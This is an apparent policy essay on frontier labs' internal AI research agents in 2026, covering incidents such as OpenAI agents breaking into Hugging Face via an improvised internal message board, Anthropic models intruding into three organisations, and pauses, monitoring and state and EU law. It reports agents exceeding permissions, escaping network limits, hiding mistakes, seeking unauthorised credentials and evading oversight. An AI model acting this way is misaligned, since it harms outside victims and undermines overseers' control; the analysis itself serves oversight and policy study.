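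| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Evaluation, after warning signs in training | Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal, and OpenAI | Early signs in late May, the break-in on 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Stopped the evaluations |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | Evaluation | The three organisations | Late July, about three months after an intrusion in April | 30 July | Stopped cybersecurity testing |

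Most of the direct evidence comes from the long-horizon model. OpenAI classes the GitHub post as an evaluation, but withdrew the model because of a wider pattern of behavior that included internal use. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they hit a barrier, whereas this one often kept trying. It spent about an hour finding a way to make the post.

When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions with its new safeguards running, the model still tried to connect to other employees' machines for no good reason. It also issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI rated both actions as low in severity, though a researcher who had lost a day's work to the shutdown might have rated it higher.

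OpenAI withdrew this model before anyone outside the company was hurt, so the case is the best evidence that a developer's own interest can restrain a research agent. But the misbehaviour also made the agent a worse assistant. An agent that forgets an instruction to keep a result private is annoying as well as risky, and OpenAI reduced both problems by training the model to remember instructions over long sessions.

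Developers' own interest is harder to rely on when an agent's misbehaviour gets its user a better result. The new monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who stands to benefit and can let the agent continue after judging the alarm to be false. OpenAI has also been tuning the safeguards to interrupt people less, and says it can do so without weakening them.

### Warnings that OpenAI let pass

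OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report give a detailed chronology of the Hugging Face break-in. On 12 May an agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplies software packages. More agents added notes, and the service became an unauthorised message board. By 26 May agents had used it to reach the internet against the rules, and around then an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the message board and probing the research network. The staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

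The agents' activity overloaded the service, which went down late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and a day later agents were on the internet again. By 13 July they had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let the evaluation continue while its agents were only breaking rules, but acted within a day once they broke a service its research used. This fits the earlier argument that a developer responds mainly to its own visible losses. The leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance, so the company only fixed the service and restarted the agents. Even on 19 July, OpenAI found the problem through an alert about its own credentials, after the agents had turned back to its internal network.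 It connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face only after that alert.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI largely accepts the criticism and concedes that, in hindsight, it should have responded faster to some early signals.

OpenAI was much quicker to tell people once it understood what had happened, informing Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Staying silent would have been very risky for OpenAI. No victim was looking for a culprit after the GitHub post, and OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose it. In the meantime, as Transformer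 points out, the company celebrated the same model's mathematical work without mentioning its misbehaviour.

### Safeguards for customers but not for tests

OpenAI admitted in its August account that it hadn't extended the safeguards on its public models to all of its internal evaluations. It later found in tests that the instructions and software surrounding the public ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also has monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. If the version in use by August had been running on these evaluations, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

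There was a legitimate reason to remove some of these protections, because an evaluation of hacking ability is meant to find the most a model can do, and a filter that blocks hacking would hide its full ability. But this doesn't explain why monitors were missing, since a system that only reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a human needn't change the score. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for evaluations and training in which its stronger models use tools.

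Before the break-in, OpenAI was already monitoring a "significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents, as well as many of its large training runs. It therefore watched its ordinary research agents more closely than the agents in these tests. Self-interest may explain the difference, because a coding agent works on the company's valuable code, while a test in an isolated environment seemed unlikely to damage anything. This supports the view that developers restrain their research agents, but the restraint depended on the company judging correctly where the danger was.

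The break-in happened during safety work. The staff were running the evaluations to decide which safeguards a model would need, but they did so without adequate protection for other people's systems. The break-in was therefore not simply a case of profit winning over safety, either.

### How Anthropic found its own break-ins

Anthropic's three cases also happened in cybersecurity evaluations. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that the company had misconfigured the tests, that three of its models were involved, and that one of them, Mythos 5, had published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to. Its own interest had not led it to search in the three months since the April intrusion. The company had suffered no outage like the one that alerted OpenAI.

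*Four AI Escapes Just Redefined “Responsible AI”*, by the research and consulting firm Forrester, counted four outside companies whose live systems the two developers' models had reached. OpenAI's fuller account in August added the Modal customer, so early counts were probably too low. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months. According to Scripps News, models had hidden mistakes, looked for credentials they weren't authorised to have, and uploaded files to the public internet. At the same time, OpenAI announced what it described as a voluntary framework for tracking and reporting such incidents.

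These late disclosures make it hard to judge how common such incidents are in ordinary research. A company that suffers a break-in may go public, as Hugging Face did, but a mistake that a research agent hides from its user has no outside victim, so the public learns of it only if the developer notices and discloses it. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent hacking evaluations and underrepresent everyday research.

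### OpenAI's pauses

Besides stopping the evaluations, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the break-in, an internal research model it had never planned to release. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. OpenAI says this came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". The large run restarted on 28 August, according to its September update *Path to Astra*.

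The two-week pause covered models intended for release, although an internal-only model had done most of the damage. The quarantine and the hold on the large run partly filled that gap. A new emergency rule may be more useful than either. It requires staff responding to the most severe alerts to pause the agents' activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For these alerts, the rule reverses the default followed on 27 June, when the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

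OpenAI also restricted internal use of its next model, Astra, before anyone had reported harm from it. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls "critical". It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI gave Astra's abilities as the reason, but it acted less than three weeks after learning what another model had done to Hugging Face.

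A second, broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. If the Press Trust's account is right, OpenAI had become much more willing to stop a run since June, when staff let one continue after finding that its agents were using an improvised message board and probing the network.

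### Anthropic's pretraining delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't satisfactory by then. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 people from its main capability teams to alignment and security.

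The 18,000 fixes are evidence of effort, but they also imply that the company had been running tens of thousands of agents on systems with many weaknesses. The number doesn't measure how serious those weaknesses were. Moving staff away from capability research is more convincing evidence, because those people would otherwise have been improving the next model.

A six-week delay to pretraining doesn't restrain the research agents Anthropic already has. They can use that time to improve the training recipe or write code, so the delay may set the next model's progress back by less than six weeks. The company's other steps affect internal use more directly. According to The Straits Times, it postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and adopted a 14-day waiting period before new models may help improve later ones.

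Amodei's statement that no incident caused the delay may well be true of the immediate decision. But Anthropic decided on the delay a few months after finding three break-ins, and Amodei announced it less than four weeks after METR reported that the company's progress had roughly doubled. It is hard to believe those events had no influence. The Axios story of 24 November probably didn't cause the delay, since a company spokesperson replying to the story already mentioned a delay to pretraining.

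Anthropic's shares were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, having fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence that a listed company can afford to announce a delay, since prices move for many reasons.

### What monitoring costs

The money and computing power that a company gives up are better evidence of restraint than its promises. Only Anthropic has published a clear share, saying that 6% to 12% of computing resources go to safety monitoring. Because the share varies "depending on the task", it seems to describe an overhead on different kinds of work. It leaves out other safety spending, such as alignment research and security staff. OpenAI wrote in August that it was investing "significantly more" computing power in monitoring its models' reasoning but gave no share, so nobody can compare the two companies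 on this.

A rough calculation suggests why a developer that considered only its own losses might hesitate to devote this much computing power to monitoring. Over a year, monitoring that takes 6% of a project's computing power uses as much as 3.1 weeks of the project's work (0.06 × 52), and at 12% it uses as much as 6.2 weeks. A two-week pause takes less time than either. If lost computing time were the only harm from an incident, monitoring would have to prevent between 1.6 and 3.1 such pauses a year to save as much time as it uses.

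An incident also takes up staff time, incurs legal fees, damages goodwill, and may delay the company's most important model. The calculation also combines Anthropic's overhead with the length of OpenAI's pause, and OpenAI's monitoring may have lower overhead. Still, before the summer of 2026, a manager who expected at most one incident a year could have concluded that thorough monitoring wasn't worth it. After two pauses in two months, the same manager would probably approve it. In this way, a developer's own interest can lead to better protection, but only after incidents change its estimate of the risk.

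### The pull of faster research

Commercial interest can also push a developer to use its agents more freely. After reading Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi concludes that "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, is the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees) but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

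A prospectus has to explain how a company will make money, and thezvi, a critic, thinks Anthropic's plays down the danger. Anthropic's later delay went further than one would expect from his reading. Yet if the company believes its business depends on agents that improve the next model, every limit on those agents hurts the business in a way that no customer's contract can offset. Competitors have the same incentive. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write its internal AI code rose a hundredfold over six months.

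Both companies have also held models back from release, which can look more restrained than it is. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was using Model 2, along with Mythos 5, "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. Customers were at no direct risk from Model 2, but the decision not to sell it did not limit its use inside the company.

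In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reports that many staff no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely, and that these models have become very difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Employees at several developers thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

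The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how representative they are or what they have seen. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But many employees presumably own shares and would lose money if their company slowed down, which makes their concern harder to dismiss. The article is good evidence that informed people inside both companies doubt their executives' restraint is enough, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are.

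### Rivals and publicity

OpenAI was the first to pause, in August, despite competition. In the same week, Anthropic said that following the safeguards in its 186-page risk report would make a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic later delayed its own pretraining without waiting for an agreement. These decisions count against the strongest version of the racing argument, that no company can slow down alone.

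The known pauses and delays lasted weeks, and a company with a lead of several months can lose a few weeks and still be ahead. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superhuman AI, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). There is no recorded case of a developer finding that safety required a year's delay, so nobody knows whether one would accept it.

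Competition for recruits can also make a developer more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had influenced them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices afterward. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The method also works only for practices that candidates can know about, so a developer gets little credit with recruits for reading its agents' logs carefully if nobody outside can tell that it does.

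Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The delay partly supports him. thezvi answers that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances. *Notes on a consequential few days*, a LessWrong post, takes the opposite view to Amodei's and argues that nobody should ever have trusted AI laboratories to pace themselves. The events of 2026 fit thezvi's answer better than either of the other two views. OpenAI withdrew its long-horizon model although nobody outside the company had been harmed and no legal order required it to. But it also missed weeks of warnings about a different model, and Anthropic didn't find its own break-ins until a competitor had admitted to one.

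Developers took most of the stronger measures after someone outside the company had been harmed. When a developer acted earlier, it had usually noticed the misbehaviour itself, and the agent had often disobeyed its users. Neither would be true if an agent quietly falsified a result that its user wanted to believe, or took a forbidden shortcut that improved the next model.

Caution about customers could even lead developers to use such agents more. Mills reports that people in and around the two companies are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. The public would then be safer from misuse by customers, but the developers would still have the models as research agents and would have less reason to make them safe enough to sell.

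## What current law requires of internal use

A developer that keeps its best model for its own researchers still has legal duties. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on the most capable models, and the three state laws explicitly mention internal use. None of these laws requires a company to get permission before using a new model in its own laboratory.

### California, New York and Illinois

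The California Legislature acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that train such models and earn more than $500 million a year.

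SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A company's own staff aren't a third party, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a new model until outsiders can use it. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment either. Without that exception, a developer would have a reason to keep outside testers away until launch.

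Other provisions do cover internal use. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

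SB 53 doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how far they rely on its output or how closely they connect it to other systems. Thirty thousand agents would be extensive use on any sensible reading. A single agent with permission to change the training code is a harder case, because the amount of use is small but the agent could do a lot of damage. In practice each company can set the threshold in its own framework, and the state can then hold the company to it. The vagueness also matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest, because "extensively" appears only in the provision on reviews. The duties to manage internal risk and report on it apply however little the company uses the model.

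Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing, and doesn't need its consent. During negotiations, legislators dropped a version of this duty that would have made the information public. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests because the legislature found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

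SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the underlying test results, so the office learns only what the company chooses to put in the summary. The law also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out unsupervised, or a model evading control. An agent that secretly weakened a safety test, as in the earlier example of the injured hospital patient, would probably fall outside this definition.

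New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A 2026 amendment brought it closer to California's law and defined large developers by revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definition of "deploy" and its undefined phrase about extensive use. Developers will send their summaries quarterly to an office in the Department of Financial Services, unless the office agrees to another schedule. They must also register before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, so a company with only internal models must register too.

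Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its definition of "deploy" also excludes giving outsiders access to a model mainly for "researching" it. The requirements for registration and internal-use summaries start on 1 January 2027, and the requirement to have a framework starts a year later. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

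The auditor can see any material it reasonably needs, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The audit requirement is the only provision in the three laws that requires an outsider to compare a company's account of its internal use with its records. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

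Only state attorneys general can sue for most of the penalties. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer is liable for breaking its own framework, making false statements about risk, or failing to publish or report what the law requires, but causing harm isn't in itself a violation.

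These sums are small for a frontier developer, but they could change a close decision. In the earlier example of the overnight run, the developer in the laboratory would lose $2 million in an incident, so the added risk had an expected cost of $18,000, against a gain of $30,000. Suppose the run also breaks the company's framework and an incident is certain to expose this. A $1 million penalty in California would raise the expected cost to $27,000, and the company would still go ahead. A further $1 million penalty in New York would raise it to $36,000, and the company would not go ahead. If the company had written a looser framework that allowed the run, it would face neither penalty.

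### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use

The AI Act regulates AI systems and, separately, the general-purpose models inside them. The developer of a highly capable model must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how to comply.

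Matteo Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025) is the fullest treatment of internal use. He notes that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But he considers it an open question whether the Act applies to a model that has never left the company, and he gives arguments on both sides.

The argument that the EU AI Act covers internal use starts with Article 2(1), which applies the Act to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use". An agent that a company builds and runs itself fits that wording even if the company never sells it.

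The largest laboratories are in California, which complicates applying the Act to them. Pistillo points to two other parts of Article 2(1), which cover organisations in the Union that use AI systems and foreign companies whose systems produce output used there. A developer with researchers in a European office could come under the first. If all the work happened in San Francisco, the case for coverage would rest on the weaker argument that an agent's results are "used in the Union" once they have helped to build a product sold there.

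Even if the EU AI Act covers an internal research agent as a system, this may have little effect, because the strictest duties on systems apply to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI research isn't on the list. The duties on models matter more, but Article 2(1)(a) mentions models only when a company places them on the market.

Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the EU law's articles, may fill this gap. Under it, if a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Kwon and Casper, drawing on Pistillo, think this would cover most internal models in operational use, because turning a model into a research agent means connecting it to tools and company computers.

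Recital 97 also makes an exception for a model used in purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that orders office supplies would qualify. An agent that writes the training code for the next commercial model is arguably essential to providing that product, though the developer could reply that its engineers would have written the code more slowly without it.

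One of the Act's two research exclusions, Article 2(6), covers any system or model that a company builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think this fits a model built for study, such as one that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, but not an agent that speeds up commercial development. The word "sole" also makes the exclusion hard to claim for a model that the company later sells. It is easier to claim for a model that the company doesn't intend to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2, although Anthropic also used that model for coding and generating data.

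Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. *AI Behind Closed Doors* interprets this period as ending when internal deployment begins, so building the agent is exempt but using it isn't. A developer could answer that the agent's work is development of a later model that is not yet in service. Both could be right, because the Act might exempt the unfinished model but still cover the agent helping to build it.

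*AI Behind Closed Doors* also considers Recital 25, on protecting research, and argues that a recital can't override a binding article. But the same principle weakens the case for covering internal models, which relies on Recital 97 to extend Article 2(1)(a) to models that the article doesn't mention. The case is therefore weaker for internal models, to which the important duties apply, than for internal systems, where it is fairly strong.

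Even if the Act applies, developers have a lot of discretion, because the Code lets them define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly a general safety framework for internal models, because the detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. That expectation doesn't fit well with their interpretation of Recital 97, because if an internal model counts as placed on the market, its developer should owe the Model Report too.

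| | Does deployment include internal use? | What must the developer assess? | Who receives it? | Is it public? | Maximum penalty | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, but separate duties cover it | Catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services, as a summary | No, but the framework is | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | No, but separate duties cover it | Catastrophic risk | Department of Financial Services, as a summary | No, but the framework is | $1m, then $3m | 1 January 2027 |
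| Illinois | No, but separate duties cover it | Catastrophic risk | Emergency Management Agency, as a summary | No, but the framework and a redacted audit will be | $1m, then $3m | 1 January 2027 (framework and audit 2028) |
| European Union | Disputed: "putting into service" includes own use | Systemic risk | AI Office | Mostly not | 3% of turnover or €15m | 2 August 2025 (fines 2026) |

### The federal order of June 2026

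Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to frontier models before release. The order sets no computing threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

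Officials who can run a model themselves should learn far more than California's emergency office can learn from a summary. But developers can refuse to give access, and because the arrangement is for access before release, it provides no obvious occasion to show the government a model that a company plans to keep in-house. The arrangement could help with internal deployment mainly if companies gave access early, before their own researchers had spent weeks using the model.

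### A model that works for ten weeks before release

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model on 1 July 2027, starts using it as a research agent the same day, and releases it ten weeks later, on 9 September. The company operates partly in all three states, sells its products in Europe and has signed the Code. It sends its quarterly summaries at the end of March, June, September and December.

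| Date | Duty | Does it remain if the company never releases the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 July | Publish a safety framework (California, New York) and register (New York, Illinois) | Yes |
| Before 1 July | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the EU's computing threshold | Only if the Act covers the model |
| 1 July | Review assessments and safeguards before extensive internal use, as the framework describes (California, New York) | Yes |
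| From 1 July | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | Yes |
| From 1 July | Assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, if the Act already applies | Only if the Act covers the model |
| 9 September | Publish transparency reports (all three states) | No |
| 9 September | Send the Model Report to the AI Office | Only if Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market |
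| 30 September | Send summaries of any internal-use assessments (all three states) | Yes |
| 1 January 2028 | Publish a framework in Illinois and begin annual audits | Yes |

Unless there is an incident, the company doesn't have to send a state any document about the model's internal use until 13 weeks after the agents start work, which is three weeks after the model's public release. The whole internal period falls between two quarterly summaries. If the company reported at the end of July instead, the states might hear after a month of internal use, provided the company had finished an assessment by then. A summary is more likely to fall due during a longer period of internal use. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, which is long enough for at least one quarterly summary.

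If the company never releases the model, most of its duties under state law remain, but it never has to publish the transparency report, the only public document specific to that model. The public would have only the framework, which covers the company's models in general and needn't mention this one.

Some duties could also depend on where the company runs the model. Crowell & Moring points out that the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. An unreleased model has no outside users, however, and the RAISE Act covers it only if the company develops or operates it at least partly in New York. A developer could perhaps avoid the RAISE Act by keeping the model off New York computers and away from its staff there. This would not avoid SB 53, which has no such limit.

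### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But the three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, so the case is a useful test of all three laws.

The definition of a reportable incident includes stealing or tampering with a frontier model's weights, but only if this causes death or injury. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, and nobody has reported stolen frontier weights or any injuries. Losing control of a model also counts only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI's loss of control over its agents did not by itself make the incident reportable.

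Harm from a catastrophic risk must also be reported. The definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but only those that kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, a tenth of the damage threshold.

OpenAI might still have had to report its agents' deception, even if it caused no harm. An incident is reportable if a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

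Getting around a network restriction isn't necessarily deception, but using a service for software packages as an unauthorised message board comes closer. The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't help OpenAI much, because its tests were meant to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and the first notes appeared during training. A stronger defence would be that the incident didn't demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase SB 53 doesn't define.

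A reasonable lawyer could have concluded that the law didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, though a cautious one would have advised reporting it. That is weak protection, given that this was probably the most serious known escape from a laboratory. Outsiders also can't use public-records requests to find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because incident reports are exempt.

The deadline also depends on when the company "discovered" the incident. If OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, it had until 4 August. If it discovered it around 26 May, when one of its teams noticed the notes and the internet access, the deadline was about 10 June, a month before the break-in. The New York and Illinois laws start a 72-hour clock once the developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Under that wording, a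 company would find it harder to argue that what a team saw didn't count as discovery because senior managers hadn't understood it.

California could still have a case under SB 53 even if no report was due. If OpenAI's framework promised safeguards that its tests lacked, the company broke the law by not following it, regardless of the scale of the damage. However, the penalties of $2,500 per violation in Attorney General Bonta's November lawsuit come from the older unfair competition law. The EU's Code calls for reports of "serious cybersecurity breaches" even when a model is never released. That fits the break-in better than the state definitions do, but it applies only if the AI Act covers the model.

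### Scope, fixed assessments and missing information

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in these laws as they stood in January 2026, before Illinois had acted. One is uncertainty about scope, meaning whether a rule covers internal use. They attribute it to legislators' assumption that companies develop a product before deploying it. A research agent doesn't fit that sequence because its developer may rely on its work while still training it. This gap is fairly small in the three states, which impose separate duties for internal use, and much larger in Europe. A federal bill that Congress has not enacted would have a similar gap because it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody.

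Another gap is that developers assess their models at fixed points, but internal models can change continuously. Between two quarterly summaries, a model could become much more capable without any single change large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. The problem is greater for research agents than for most software because they often help write the training code and tools that change them.

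The EU's Code ties reassessment to events such as giving a model new tools or more computing power, which is a better trigger than a quarterly deadline. But the developer decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case that the model was safe. A developer that wants to avoid a new assessment can treat a large change as a series of small ones.

The last gap is missing information. Officials often can't ask about a system unless they know it exists, and an internal system may give them no sign that it does. Registration in New York and Illinois identifies the developers but not the models they run. Identifying the developer adds little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are already well known, and officials can't check whether a summary from such a company is accurate. Illinois's audits should help from 2028, though an auditor who visits once a year could miss a model that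 staff used for only a few weeks.

Employees could fill part of this gap. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. But these protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher without that responsibility who sees an agent misbehave may have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law. Illinois has protections similar to SB 53's, while the RAISE Act has none.

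The information gap is probably the most serious, because it makes the other two harder to fix. A regulator that could see what a company's agents were doing would know when they had changed enough to need another assessment, and would have less need for a precise definition of extensive use.

### Why legislators spared most research

California's legislators deliberately chose a light approach. A State Assembly committee analysing an earlier version of SB 53 explained that the bill set no particular standards and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to the final law's findings, major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough. The legislature therefore made an existing practice compulsory and more consistent, without defining what makes a laboratory safe.

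Legislators also wanted to protect research that poses little danger. California's findings mention avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier, and New York exempts academic research at its universities. In the EU, Recital 25 refers to freedom of science and the need not to undermine research and development. Kwon and Casper accept that too broad a rule could discourage useful experiments, and that companies have legitimate trade secrets.

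These are good reasons to exempt universities, small firms and weak models, most of which already fall below the computing and revenue thresholds. The reasons are less convincing for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents on a frontier model. Trade secrets are a reason to keep information from the public and competitors, but a regulator can receive it in confidence, as banking and nuclear regulators do.

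Legislators wrote SB 53 in 2025, before the break-ins of summer 2026. From 2027, the law requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The required review doesn't cover "deploy" and "critical safety incident", the two definitions that most limit what the state learns about internal use. New York's office has more freedom because it can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new law.

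## Proposals for disclosure and outside inspection

Officials in California, and soon in New York and Illinois, learn about a company's research agents mostly from summaries the company writes. Researchers and the companies have proposed several ways to show outsiders more, ranging from improving a company's own records to placing outside assessors in its laboratories.

### Logs

Companies can only disclose records they have kept, so *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* calls on them to log all internal use of their frontier models, search the logs for signs of scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), and follow up anything suspicious. The post recommends this even for companies that fully trust their employees, because the main risk it addresses comes from the model. As models become more capable, companies would also need controls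 that can intervene while a model is working.

Outsiders learn nothing from logs alone, but other checks depend on them. For example, a court can order a developer to hand over its logs, and an auditor can compare them with the company's claims. OpenAI said in November that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. If so, it already does much of what the post recommends.

The practical objection to monitoring is the number of false alarms. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents finished one session a day and the monitoring system wrongly flagged 1% of sessions, staff would have 300 false alarms to read every day. They could make the system less sensitive, but it would then miss more real trouble. The post proposes starting with reviews after the fact and saving live intervention for the most urgent cases. Delaney and colleagues would have companies report both how many known bad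 actions their monitors catch and how often they raise false alarms, so that a regulator could judge the trade-off.

### Incident reports

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a voluntary framework for tracking and reporting incidents. This goes further, because outsiders learn about some failures. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also been reviewing its agents' recent activity and notifying organisations whose systems they affected. These notices mainly strengthen the liability check, since a victim can't sue or ask for compensation without knowing whose agent broke in.

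The framework's weakness is that no outsider can make OpenAI report an incident, or report it sooner. Some of the incidents OpenAI disclosed alongside it may have been nearly half a year old. State law doesn't require reports of most escapes that injure nobody, because its definition of a reportable incident leaves them out.

CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports a stronger proposal, made on 13 October by around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want an international body to keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. Other developers could then learn of a problem early. Anthropic looked for its own break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one, and might have looked sooner if OpenAI had registered the warning signs of late May.

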